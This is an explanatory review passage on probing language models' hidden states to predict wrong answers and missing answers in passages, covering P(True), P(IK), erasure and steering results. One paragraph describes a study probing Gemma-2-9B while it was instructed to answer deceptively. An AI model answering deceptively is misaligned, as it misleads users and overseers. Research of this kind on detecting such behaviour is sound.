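# Probing Language Models for What They Know and Cannot Answer

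## What a probe measures and what it means for a model to know

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can answer a factual question just as fluently whether or not it learned the fact in training. Probing is a way to look for that difference inside the model. Researchers record the numbers the model computes while processing the question, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to use them to predict, for example, whether the answer will be wrong or whether a supplied document contains the answer. The method predates the chatbots built on such models. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to work from 2015 that looked for grammatical properties in word representations.

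A probe that works can warn that a model may not know the answer to a question, even if nobody understands why the probe works. The claim that the model holds some internal record of what it does and doesn't know is more ambitious, and needs more evidence than a good classification score.

### From a prompt to probabilities

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, looks up a list of numbers for each one, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. A layer adds to each list rather than replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, write the update (leaving out some rescaling) as

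h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Attn(ℓ) is the contribution of layer ℓ's attention module, which mostly moves information from one token's position to another's. MLP(ℓ) is the contribution of the layer's feed-forward network, which works on each position separately and often retrieves facts. The running total h(ℓ) is the token's hidden state at that layer, also called its activation. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) mainly studies Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. Counting the starting list, the model has 29 hidden states at the last token of every prompt.

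After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 152,000 of them in Qwen3-1.7B). Each logit is a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j))

The model generates an answer one token at a time, appending each token to the text before picking the next. It computes the probabilities for the first token from a single hidden state, the one at the end of the prompt, so a probe on that state uses the same numbers that produce those probabilities.

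### Where researchers place the probe

Tokens in these models can't attend to later ones, so the last token of the question is the first whose hidden state can reflect the whole question. A probe on that state forecasts whether the model will answer correctly before it has written anything. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) points out a limit of this approach. If the model samples two answers to the same question and only one is right, the hidden state at the end of the question is the same for both, so the probe can't tell which is right.

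Orgad and colleagues moved the probe to the tokens that hold the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. With Mistral-7b-instruct on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, probes separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.85 at the last answer token and 0.71 at the last token of the whole response. The gain at the answer token is real, but the task is different, because the model has already written the answer that the probe classifies as right or wrong.

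When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, it can be probed at many positions between the question and the answer, such as the end of each step or the token just before the final answer. The hidden state at these positions already reflects the reasoning so far, so a good probe score at step five is weak evidence of what the model had represented by the end of the question.

### Two standard probes

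Both standard probes are linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers, and both need labelled examples. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) collected theirs in the usual way. They gave a model each question, stored the hidden state at the question's last token, let the model answer with its most probable tokens, and marked the answer right or wrong against a reference. They chose which layer to use on 10,000 questions that they then set aside, because the best of 29 layers will seem to carry a little signal by chance even when none of them does.

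Logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. With 2,048 weights and a few hundred questions, the probe can easily fit noise. Kazei, who had 784 questions, first compressed each hidden state to 16 numbers and measured accuracy only on questions not used for fitting.

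The difference-of-means probe skips the fitting. Take the average hidden state over the questions the model got right and the average over those it got wrong. Let w be the first average minus the second, and μ the midpoint between them. A new hidden state h then gets the score

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / |w|

which is its distance from the midpoint along the line that joins the two averages. A positive score predicts a correct answer.

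Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. The model answered two questions correctly, with states (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two wrongly, with states (1, 3) and (1, 1). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), so w = (3, −1), with length √10 ≈ 3.16, and the midpoint is μ = (2.5, 1.5). A new question has state (3, 2). Subtracting the midpoint leaves (0.5, 0.5), the product with w is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and dividing by 3.16 gives about 0.32. The probe predicts "correct", but by a smaller margin than for the two correct training states, which score 0.63 and 2.53.

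The mean difference ignores how widely each class spreads around its average. This does no harm in the toy example, because the pooled spread is the same in both dimensions, but it can make a probe much worse in real models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions ranging from the plain mean difference to one corrected for spread, which is roughly the direction logistic regression estimates when both classes spread in the same way. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best directions reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the plain mean difference reached 0.60 to 0.89. The mean difference does have the advantage of needing little data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from 160 questions, and 2,560 worked as well as the full 48,540.

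A difference of means also depends on what the researcher chose to contrast. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to show whether a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use. Two directions built with the same prompt wording on different items were nearly identical (cosine similarity 0.9995), but two built with different wordings of the same contrast were about 68 degrees apart. Correctness probes may have less of this problem because their two classes come from graded answers rather than contrasting prompts, but their directions could similarly depend on the choice of questions.

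### Four labels that pass for "knowing"

A probe learns whatever label its training examples carry, and the literature on what models know uses at least four labels. They are easy to confuse because they often agree, but a case from Kazei shows how they can differ. Asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, Qwen3-1.7B confidently named the wrong man. The winner was Rod Steiger, and the fact was probably in the training data. Suppose the question also came with a passage about that year's Best Picture that never mentions the actors, and the model made the same mistake.

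| Label | What settles it | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| The passage lacks the answer | The supplied text | Yes |
| The model never learned the fact | What training left in the model | Unclear, though it probably met the fact |
| The coming answer will be wrong | The model's own output, graded | Yes |
| The statement "Rod Steiger won" is false | The world | No |

A model can also give the right answer without having learned the fact. If the passage contains Steiger's name, the model can copy it. If asked which country Hungerford is in, a question from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' set, a model might guess correctly because the name looks English.

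Researchers have their own terms for these labels. An unanswerable question is either one whose passage lacks the answer or one that has no settled answer at all, so it helps to check which meaning an author intends. The knowledge boundary is the line between what a model can answer from training and what it can't. In-advance correctness is the third label, predicted before the first answer token. A truth direction is a line in the space of hidden states along which true and false statements separate.

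The second label is hard to assign because nobody can look up what a model has learned, so researchers infer it from behaviour. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) samples several answers to each question and counts the fact as known if all are correct and as unknown if all are wrong. The rule gives no label when only some are correct. Sadeghi and Becker took six answers, one greedy (the most probable token at every step) and five sampled, and checked whether any was correct. They also calculated that if the correct answer has a 5% chance of coming up each time, five samples will all miss it 77% of the time. They therefore describe their labels as showing whether a correct answer is reachable, and don't call that knowledge. This distinction seems right, and it applies to most of the "known" and "unknown" labels in the field.

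A probe can also track a different property from the one its makers intended. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether the result is true. If so, a probe presented as a detector of factual errors would miss confident errors that the model assembles from knowledge it recalls.

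### Scoring a probe

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In the toy example, both correct states outrank both wrong ones, so AUROC is 1. If a fifth question were answered wrongly with a score of 1.0, five of the six pairs would be in order and AUROC would be 0.83. AUROC needs no cut-off or probabilities, so it suits the difference-of-means score. But because it doesn't involve a cut-off, it can't be used to decide when to raise the alarm.

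F1 does need a cut-off. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that were correctly flagged) and recall (the share of cases that should have been flagged and were). A probe that flags everything scores 0.67 on a balanced set, so a probe can have an F1 in the 0.60s without distinguishing between cases.

To compute calibration error, we group predictions by stated probability, find the gap between the average stated probability and the fraction of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighting by group size. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives a probability of 60% has no calibration error, but its probabilities don't help identify which answers are wrong. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A stated probability of 80%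 scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, while 50% scores 0.25 either way. Lower is better for both measures.

### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

A probe's high score may reflect its own capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes for parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurs, and trained the probes to predict these tags. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising words. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, while a small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The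 network was only 0.1 points more accurate on real parts of speech but could memorise far more, which is a good argument for keeping probes linear.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need controls but objected to this one. The control task gives each word a single tag, although a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. Pure memorisation is therefore the best possible strategy, and the task hardly resembles language. Belinkov raises a more practical difficulty for questions about knowledge, which is that the control is built around recurring words and it is unclear how to extend it to properties of whole sentences. Researchers can instead shuffle the labels or score a direction unrelated to the concept. They can also train a text-only baseline, a predictor given the question but no hidden states, because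 part of a probe's success can come from the question's wording.

### Readable is not the same as used

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information can be extracted from the model's hidden states. Researchers fit the probe after training, so the model doesn't depend on it, and later layers may ignore the pattern it detects. This hardly matters if the probe is only used to warn that an answer may be wrong, but it matters a great deal for the claim that the model uses information about what it doesn't know. Researchers can test that claim by changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes.

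One test erases the direction:

h′ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

In the toy example, this moves the state (3, 2) to (0.9, 2.7). Every state now gets the same score, so the probe can't tell right from wrong. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this idea to BERT, a model that fills in words. They repeatedly fitted a probe and erased its direction until no linear probe could recover the property. Removing fine-grained parts of speech cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56%. A probe was also 85% accurate at identifying where phrases start, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common class, but erasing that information didn't reduce word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%.

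Barez and colleagues note that unchanged behaviour doesn't prove the model wasn't using the information, because it may hold a second copy or reach the same result by another route. If behaviour does get worse, the cause may be the removal of something else that lay along the same direction, which is why the random control matters.

The other test adds the direction, h′ = h + αw, where α sets the strength. If a push toward "unknown" makes the model decline more questions than a random push of comparable size, the direction has some influence on the output. But the direction that best predicts a property need not be the best one for changing the model's behavior. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker's best probe direction shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the plain mean difference did, at equal disturbance to unrelated text. A direction can also matter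 to the computation without being useful for steering. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a decodable sign of failure in medical question answering. Erasing it lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, but adding a fixed direction did not correct the failures.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines a single probe that separates true from false statements in the model Gemma-2-9B, which had instructions to answer deceptively. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a few active features out of many thousands. They ranked the features by weight in the probe and, separately, by influence on the logit margin, the difference between the raw scores for "True" and "False". The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that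 ranked high in both flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Across repeated runs, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to about 10% against 6%, though the order held. In a sample of 800, 86 answers flipped from "True" to "False" and 4 flipped the other way, so removing the shared features biased the model toward "False" without making its answers more truthful.

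## Scores in which models rate their own answers and knowledge

The simplest alternative to a probe is to ask the model. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tried this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, and much of the later work on models' self-knowledge starts from their two scores. P(True) is the probability a model gives to a proposed answer being correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the predicted probability that the model can answer a question, estimated before any answer is proposed. P(True) concerns a fact about the world, such as whether Rod Steiger won an Academy Award, regardless of who proposed the answer, while P(IK) concerns the model, since different models can answer different questions.

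Later studies agree that both scores carry some information. But P(True) ranges from good to useless depending on the model and task, and only a small part of what P(IK) captures seems specific to the model.

### Asking the model about its answer

Kadavath and colleagues used models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), mostly without training as chat assistants. The largest gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions as long as the options were labeled with letters. But choosing among four options only requires comparing them, and accuracy and calibration both fell sharply when "none of the above" replaced the last option. They therefore asked the models about one answer at a time.

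To compute P(True), they first sample an answer at temperature 1, which means drawing each token at random with exactly the probability the model gives it. A new prompt then repeats the question, presents the sampled text as the "Proposed Answer", and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. The prompt stops just before the letter, so the researchers can read the model's probability for each option. If we rescale the two probabilities to sum to 1, then

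P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z(A) − z(B))))

where z(A) − z(B) is the logit margin between the two letters. A margin of 3 gives a P(True) of 0.95. The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden state's numbers, so P(True) has the same form as a logistic regression probe. The difference is that the weights come from the model's own training, and nobody fitted them to examples of right and wrong answers. The hidden state also comes after the proposed answer and the request to judge it, so P(True) can't serve as a forecast.

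A model may have particular trouble judging its own answers, because its wrong answers are ones it already treats as plausible. This fits the finding that models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them, though that may also be because smaller models make cruder mistakes.

With a fixed prompt containing six worked examples, the 52B model's P(True) separated right from wrong answers noticeably, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. For instance, almost every arithmetic answer scored above 0.5. Putting 20 examples from the same task into the prompt improved calibration much more than AUROC, plausibly because the examples show how often answers on that task are right, which shifts all the scores without changing their order much.

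Showing the model more of its own answers also improved the scores on all the short-answer tasks, but helped less with computer code and multi-step maths problems. The researchers sampled five answers, listed them as "brainstormed ideas", and asked whether one of them was right. In their example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The list has Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model is asked whether Monroe is right. The list lets the model compare the candidates, and the repetition is also a clue. Combining the five samples with 20 examples gave the lowest (best) Brier score in every case.

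Larger models were almost always better at judging answers. The gap between a model's overall accuracy and its accuracy on answers with P(True) above 0.5 also widened with model size, which Kadavath and colleagues took as a sign that checking improves faster than answering. The trend is harder to see in the Brier scores, because the smallest models fail nearly every coding problem and can score well by always giving a P(True) near zero.

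### P(True) as a baseline since 2025

Researchers now mostly compute P(True) as a baseline for their own methods, so the published scores come from many models, prompts and tasks. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, showed models full responses to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, asked if each response was correct, and measured the probability of "yes". Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, reported results for short factual questions. Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, did so for questions about tables, asking "Is your answer correct?" in a second turn. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, included P(True) among 22 methods for detecting false answers.

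| Model | Task | AUROC of P(True) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | TriviaQA | 0.89 | Cao and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-12B | TriviaQA | 0.74 | Cao and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-12B | Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.61 | Cao and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | MMLU | 0.86 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Llama3.1-8B | MMLU | 0.81 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Llama3-70B | MMLU | 0.58 | Xiao and colleagues |
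| GPT-4o | TableBench (tables) | 0.77 | Voss |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | TableBench (tables) | 0.42 | Voss |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Six datasets | 0.50 to 0.68 | Hussain and Kantarcioglu |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the best models of late 2026 may behave differently. Larger models did better in some cases. On TriviaQA, the Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 0.83, 0.87 and 0.89. But on MMLU, Llama3-70B scored far below the related and much smaller Llama3.1-8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 0.42 is worse than chance, which means its wrong answers tended to get a higher P(True) than its right ones.

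Scores with a good AUROC can also be poorly calibrated. When Llama3.1-8B wrote database queries, Xiao and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.89 but an average calibration error of 35 percentage points. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found poor calibration in models trained as assistants with human feedback, and dividing the logits by 2.5 largely fixed it on three multiple-choice evaluations. For example, that division reduces a logit margin of 3 to 1.2, which lowers P(True) from 0.95 to 0.77. It never changes which of two answers scores higher, so AUROC stays the same. Rescaling might therefore fix the calibration of the database scores, but it can't improve Llama3-70B's AUROC of 0.58.

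Methods that compare several sampled answers often do better than self-ratings. On TableBench, Voss sampled five answers per question and used the share that agreed with the most common one. This gave an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.85 on three models, compared with 0.42 to 0.70 for P(True), but it takes five model calls per question instead of two. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, maths and coding, and the two best overall also measure agreement among sampled answers.

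Cao and colleagues combined the two approaches in an update of the five-sample prompt. They sample eight extra answers and use a small language model to group those that are compatible in meaning. Each group becomes a lettered option in a multiple-choice question, with "None of the above" at the end, and the confidence score is the probability the model gives to the letter of the answer under test. With one answer and no extra samples, the method reduces to P(True). The extra samples raised Gemma-3-12B from 0.74 to 0.93 on TriviaQA, and all seven models reached 0.92 to 0.94. Listing the samples without grouping them gave 0.87 to 0.91, because compatible answers then split the probability between them. Plain P(True) therefore scores poorly partly because of how the question is put to the model, at least for short factual answers.

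The comparison with probes is less clear. On HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured 0.60 for P(True) on Llama-3.3-70B and 0.91 for a linear probe trained on labelled answers. But a text-similarity measure that uses no hidden states reached 0.77, so some of the probe's lead may come from the wording. On RAGTruth, where the model answers from retrieved documents, P(True) scored 0.55 and the same probe scored 0.46.

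*MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports even lower scores for P(True), from 0.42 to 0.50. These results come from two 2023 models, and a different model wrote the wrong answers on TriviaQA, so they are weak evidence of how well recent models judge their own answers.

### Training a model to predict whether it knows

P(IK) needs training, because no part of an ordinary language model outputs it. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and marked each one right or wrong. If 20 were right, the training set got 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The training loss for a prediction p on those copies is

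L(p) = −20 log p − 10 log(1 − p)

which is smallest where 20/p = 10/(1 − p), at p = 2/3. Copying the question is thus a simple way of training towards the fraction of right answers, a soft label, instead of a yes or no.

The prediction comes from a value head, an extra output that turns the model's hidden state at the last token into a single logit. The researchers trained this head together with the entire model, so P(IK) in its original form is not a linear probe on a frozen model, though it resembles one. Training may have changed the hidden states to make correctness easier to read. A high AUROC therefore shows that the model can learn to predict its successes, but not whether the information was readable before training. The researchers also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, but they saw no major gains in early experiments.

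A weakness of the labels is that they measure how often the model succeeds, which can be well above zero even when it knows nothing relevant. Kadavath and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt from the researcher Owain Evans, "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". Of those 100 numbers, 74 are composite, meaning they have divisors other than 1 and themselves. A model that picked at random would earn a label of about 0.74 even if it couldn't tell a composite number from a prime. Similarly, guessing on yes/no questions is right half the time.

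Later researchers also use the name P(IK) for other things. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) uses it for a small neural network that reads the last token's state in a frozen vision-language model. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses it for the share of 20 sampled answers that are correct, with no predictor. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a method for the same purpose that needs no training. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to choose between solving a problem and delegating it. It grades those choices against what the model can do after that training, which is sensible when training changes the abilities being predicted.

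### How far P(IK) carries over to new tasks

Kadavath and colleagues trained one 52B model on TriviaQA alone and another on TriviaQA, arithmetic, LAMBADA (filling in a missing word in a passage) and writing Python functions. Neither training set included GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems. For the AUROC, a question counts as known if more than half of the 30 answers were right.

| Test task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, TriviaQA only | Brier score, four tasks |
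|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model still ranked arithmetic questions very well. These questions are fairly easy to rank because they range from "4 plus 9" to "622 * 363 - 596", and the length of the numbers is a strong clue to which ones the model will get wrong. The other three tasks scored between 0.61 and 0.69, which is better than chance but far below the score on TriviaQA. Larger models generalised better.

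Calibration on new tasks was often poor. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained model gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%. Training on all four tasks fixed this. GSM8K is more informative because neither model was trained on it. Broader training raised AUROC on GSM8K from 0.624 to 0.752 and improved calibration, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The GSM8K Brier scores look better than they should because the model fails most of those problems and gives them low scores.

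P(IK) also responds to information in the prompt, although the training questions came without any source material. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the 52B model's P(IK) was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%. Relevant articles also raised the average P(IK) on TriviaQA questions, and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. P(IK) therefore tracks whether the model will answer correctly, even when the answer comes from the prompt, so it can't be read as a measure of what the model learned in training.

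An experiment with hints for GSM8K problems suggests that P(IK) does not rise with just any extra text. Showing more of a correct solution generally raised the score. Hints from failed solutions gave lower scores than correct hints, though they still misled the model to some extent. Hints from other problems lowered the score.

### Does P(IK) track the model or the difficulty of the question?

A model could predict its successes well just by learning which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12B models, A and B, that had the same architecture but different training data. One was trained on four copies of a high-quality dataset, and the other on one copy mixed with a larger, lower-quality collection of web text. They trained each model to predict P(IK) from its own right and wrong answers on TriviaQA. They then looked at the test questions that only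 one of the two could answer. Only model A could answer 650 of these, and only model B could answer the other 826.

| Who answers correctly | Average P(IK) from model A | Average P(IK) from model B |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| B alone | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gives the higher average P(IK) to the set of questions it can answer itself, by 5.5 points for A and 6.8 for B. If P(IK) reflected only general difficulty, both models would give the higher average to whichever set was easier. The scores therefore reflect something specific to each model, but the effect is small, and the scores for the two sets overlap heavily. The effect also doesn't show that a model checks whether it knows a particular fact, since each model learned from its own record of right and wrong answers and may have picked up which topics it tends to do well on.

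To address this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they started from each model and trained one predictor of A's successes and another of B's. For A's successes, the starting model made almost no difference (AUROC 0.8633 from A and 0.8631 from B). For B's, starting from B gave 0.8717 and starting from A gave 0.8460. These results could mean that B is a slightly better starting point for any prediction and that each model is slightly better at predicting its own successes. If the two effects add up, each is worth about 0.013 AUROC. That is a tiny advantage for self-prediction, and the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

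Larger and newer models gave similar results. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU. When the predictor saw the response, Qwen did better on both models' answers, probably because it knows more of the right answers. When the predictor saw only the question (the P(IK) setting), the two were about equally good at predicting either model's success. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would be about as accurate, and comparing accuracies could easily miss a small advantage.

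Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for such an advantage with linear probes on frozen models, which also avoids the problem of training the whole model. They predicted whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states at the end of the question or those of other models given the same question. On full test sets, a model's own states had no consistent advantage. However, pairs of models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that predicts one model's success will mostly predict the other's.

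On factual questions where the models disagreed, probing a model's own states worked better than the best outside probe, closing about 5% of the gap to a perfect score. With a 32B model added to the outside predictors, the advantage was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC for the three smaller models. There was no advantage in maths, even where the models disagreed. This may be because models differ in which facts they have stored, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends mostly on the problem itself.

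## Detecting that a passage does not contain the answer

In reading comprehension, a model gets a passage with each question and should answer from the passage alone. A question is unanswerable if the passage lacks the answer, so the label depends only on the text. Any careful reader could work out the label, so a successful probe suggests that the model has compared the question with the passage, which is different from tracking the limits of its own memory.

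### Four sets of unanswerable questions

Unanswerable questions are only useful for testing a probe if they look answerable. If the passage is off-topic, a probe could succeed just by detecting that the question and passage are about different subjects. For SQuAD 2.0, people wrote unanswerable questions that seem to fit a Wikipedia paragraph. For example, one paragraph explains that Norman architecture in England came after Anglo-Saxon and before Early Gothic. The question "What architecture type came after Early Gothic?" reuses the paragraph's words, but the paragraph doesn't answer it.

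Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, each paired with a Wikipedia article in which annotators marked the paragraph that answers the search. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) makes unanswerable versions by replacing that paragraph with the other paragraph in the article closest in meaning to the search. MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs, so the paper similarly replaces one or more of these with similar paragraphs that don't help.

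A model may know the answer from training even when the passage does not contain it. One Natural Questions item pairs a question about when the NBA added the three-point line with a paragraph about a soccer league that also had such a line. The item counts as unanswerable even if the model learned the date in training. RepLiQA avoids this problem by using documents on topics that don't appear on the web, such as a café in a town called Newville that organises "Saturday Morning Miles".

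### The first probes for missing answers

Slobodkin and colleagues studied three models trained to follow instructions, with 11 to 30 billion parameters. When prompted only for an answer, the models usually gave one whether or not the passage contained it. On Natural Questions, the smallest model, Flan-T5, had an F1 of 5.7 out of 100 for identifying unanswerable questions in its replies. Telling it to reply "unanswerable" when the passage lacked the answer raised this to 85.6. But across models and datasets, this instruction reduced exact-match accuracy on answerable questions by about 7% in relative terms.

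They used probes to test whether the hidden states contained this information even without the hint. For each dataset, they took 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, recorded the last layer's hidden state at the first generated token, and fitted a logistic regression. As a control, they fitted the same classifier to the first layer, where the token's hidden state does not yet reflect the passage. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three models. Its last row is calculated from the share of unanswerable questions in each test set.

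| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's replies, plain prompt | 37–46 | 6–22 | 7–17 |
| Model's replies, prompt with hint | 85–92 | 84–86 | 54–75 |
| Probe on last layer, plain prompt | 83–90 | 86–87 | 76–78 |
| Probe on first layer, plain prompt | 39–48 | 23–42 | 15–47 |
| Flagging every question | 67 | 82 | 57 |

The last-layer probes beat the models' own replies to the same prompt by a wide margin. But the first layer is a weak control, since flagging every question as unanswerable gives a higher F1. On Natural Questions, 69% of the test questions are unanswerable, so the probes lead that baseline by only about 4 to 6 points. The results on the other two datasets are much more convincing.

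A text-only baseline is a better control. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) compared logistic regression probes on six newer open models with a classifier based on word frequencies, which trailed the probes by at least 44 AUROC points on SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. On MuSiQue the classifier scored 0.48, about chance, because every question appeared once with the right paragraphs and once with a near copy of them. These results rule out simple vocabulary cues, but a text-only method that compares the question with the passage, such as a second language model, could still do well.

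Probes trained on one dataset partly work on others. In Slobodkin and colleagues' tests, F1 fell on the new datasets but stayed well above the first-layer scores. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on SQuAD 2.0 and tested them on MuSiQue, then did the reverse, and measured an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.90 across all six models. Within a single dataset, the average was 0.94 to 0.98.

A good prompt can work better than a probe that detects missing answers. Kamiński and colleagues used probes trained on other datasets to replace a model's answer with a fixed refusal whenever the probe fired. This raised the share of correct behaviour by 15 to 21 points on four models, across passage questions, maths problems and questions nobody can answer. A one-line instruction to abstain beat the probes by 5 to 9 points.

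### Erasing the signal

Slobodkin and colleagues also tested whether a model uses the information about answerability in its hidden states. They applied an erasure method that changes the states as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from recovering the answerability label. They fitted it to Flan-UL2's last-layer states on SQuAD 2.0 and applied it when the model generated its first token. F1 for identifying unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2.

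Some of that drop could come from general damage to the model, because exact-match accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, and they report no comparison with erasing random directions.

Intervening at the last layer was also almost certain to have some effect, because the model computes its logits directly from that layer's state. Making the average state the same for answerable and unanswerable questions also makes the average logit of each first token about the same. The result shows that the model's first token depended on a difference in the last layer, but we can learn little from it about whether the model used that difference earlier to decide how to respond.

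### A direction chosen by its effect on the reply

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) replaced the trained classifier with a difference of means. They used Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on all four datasets. Each dataset had 1,200 questions for computing directions, 800 for validation and 2,000 for testing, half of them unanswerable. In every prompt, they instructed the model to check whether the passage answered the question and to reply "unanswerable" if it did not.

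They computed a candidate direction for each layer and each token position between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. Each direction points from answerable to unanswerable questions.

To choose among the candidates, they added each one to the model's hidden state at its own layer and position on the validation questions. They then measured the probability p(un) of "un", the first token of "unanswerable" in both models, and averaged its log-odds over the K questions:

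ψ = (1/K) Σᵢ log[pᵢ(un) / (1 − pᵢ(un))]

For example, increasing p(un) from 1% to 50% raises the log-odds from −4.6 to 0. The candidate with the highest ψ was kept. This candidate was always at layer 16 of 32 for Llama, and at layer 26 or 27 of 48 for Gemma.

This procedure picks the direction that most strongly pushes the model towards "un", which may not be the direction that best separates the two kinds of question. Sadeghi and Becker found the difference between these two directions less clear for the concept "unknown" than for truthfulness and sentiment, so it may matter less here.

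To classify a new question, Lavi and colleagues projected its hidden state onto the chosen direction and labelled the question unanswerable if the score exceeded a threshold. They chose the threshold that came closest to catching every unanswerable question with no false alarms, measuring closeness by

√((1 − share caught)² + (false alarm rate)²)

A threshold that catches 80% with 15% false alarms is thus at a distance of 0.25.

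The direction had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.99 on the dataset it was derived from. A logistic regression baseline was slightly better at classification, with an average macro F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for answerable and unanswerable questions) of 87, compared with 83 for the direction.

### Transfer depends heavily on the threshold

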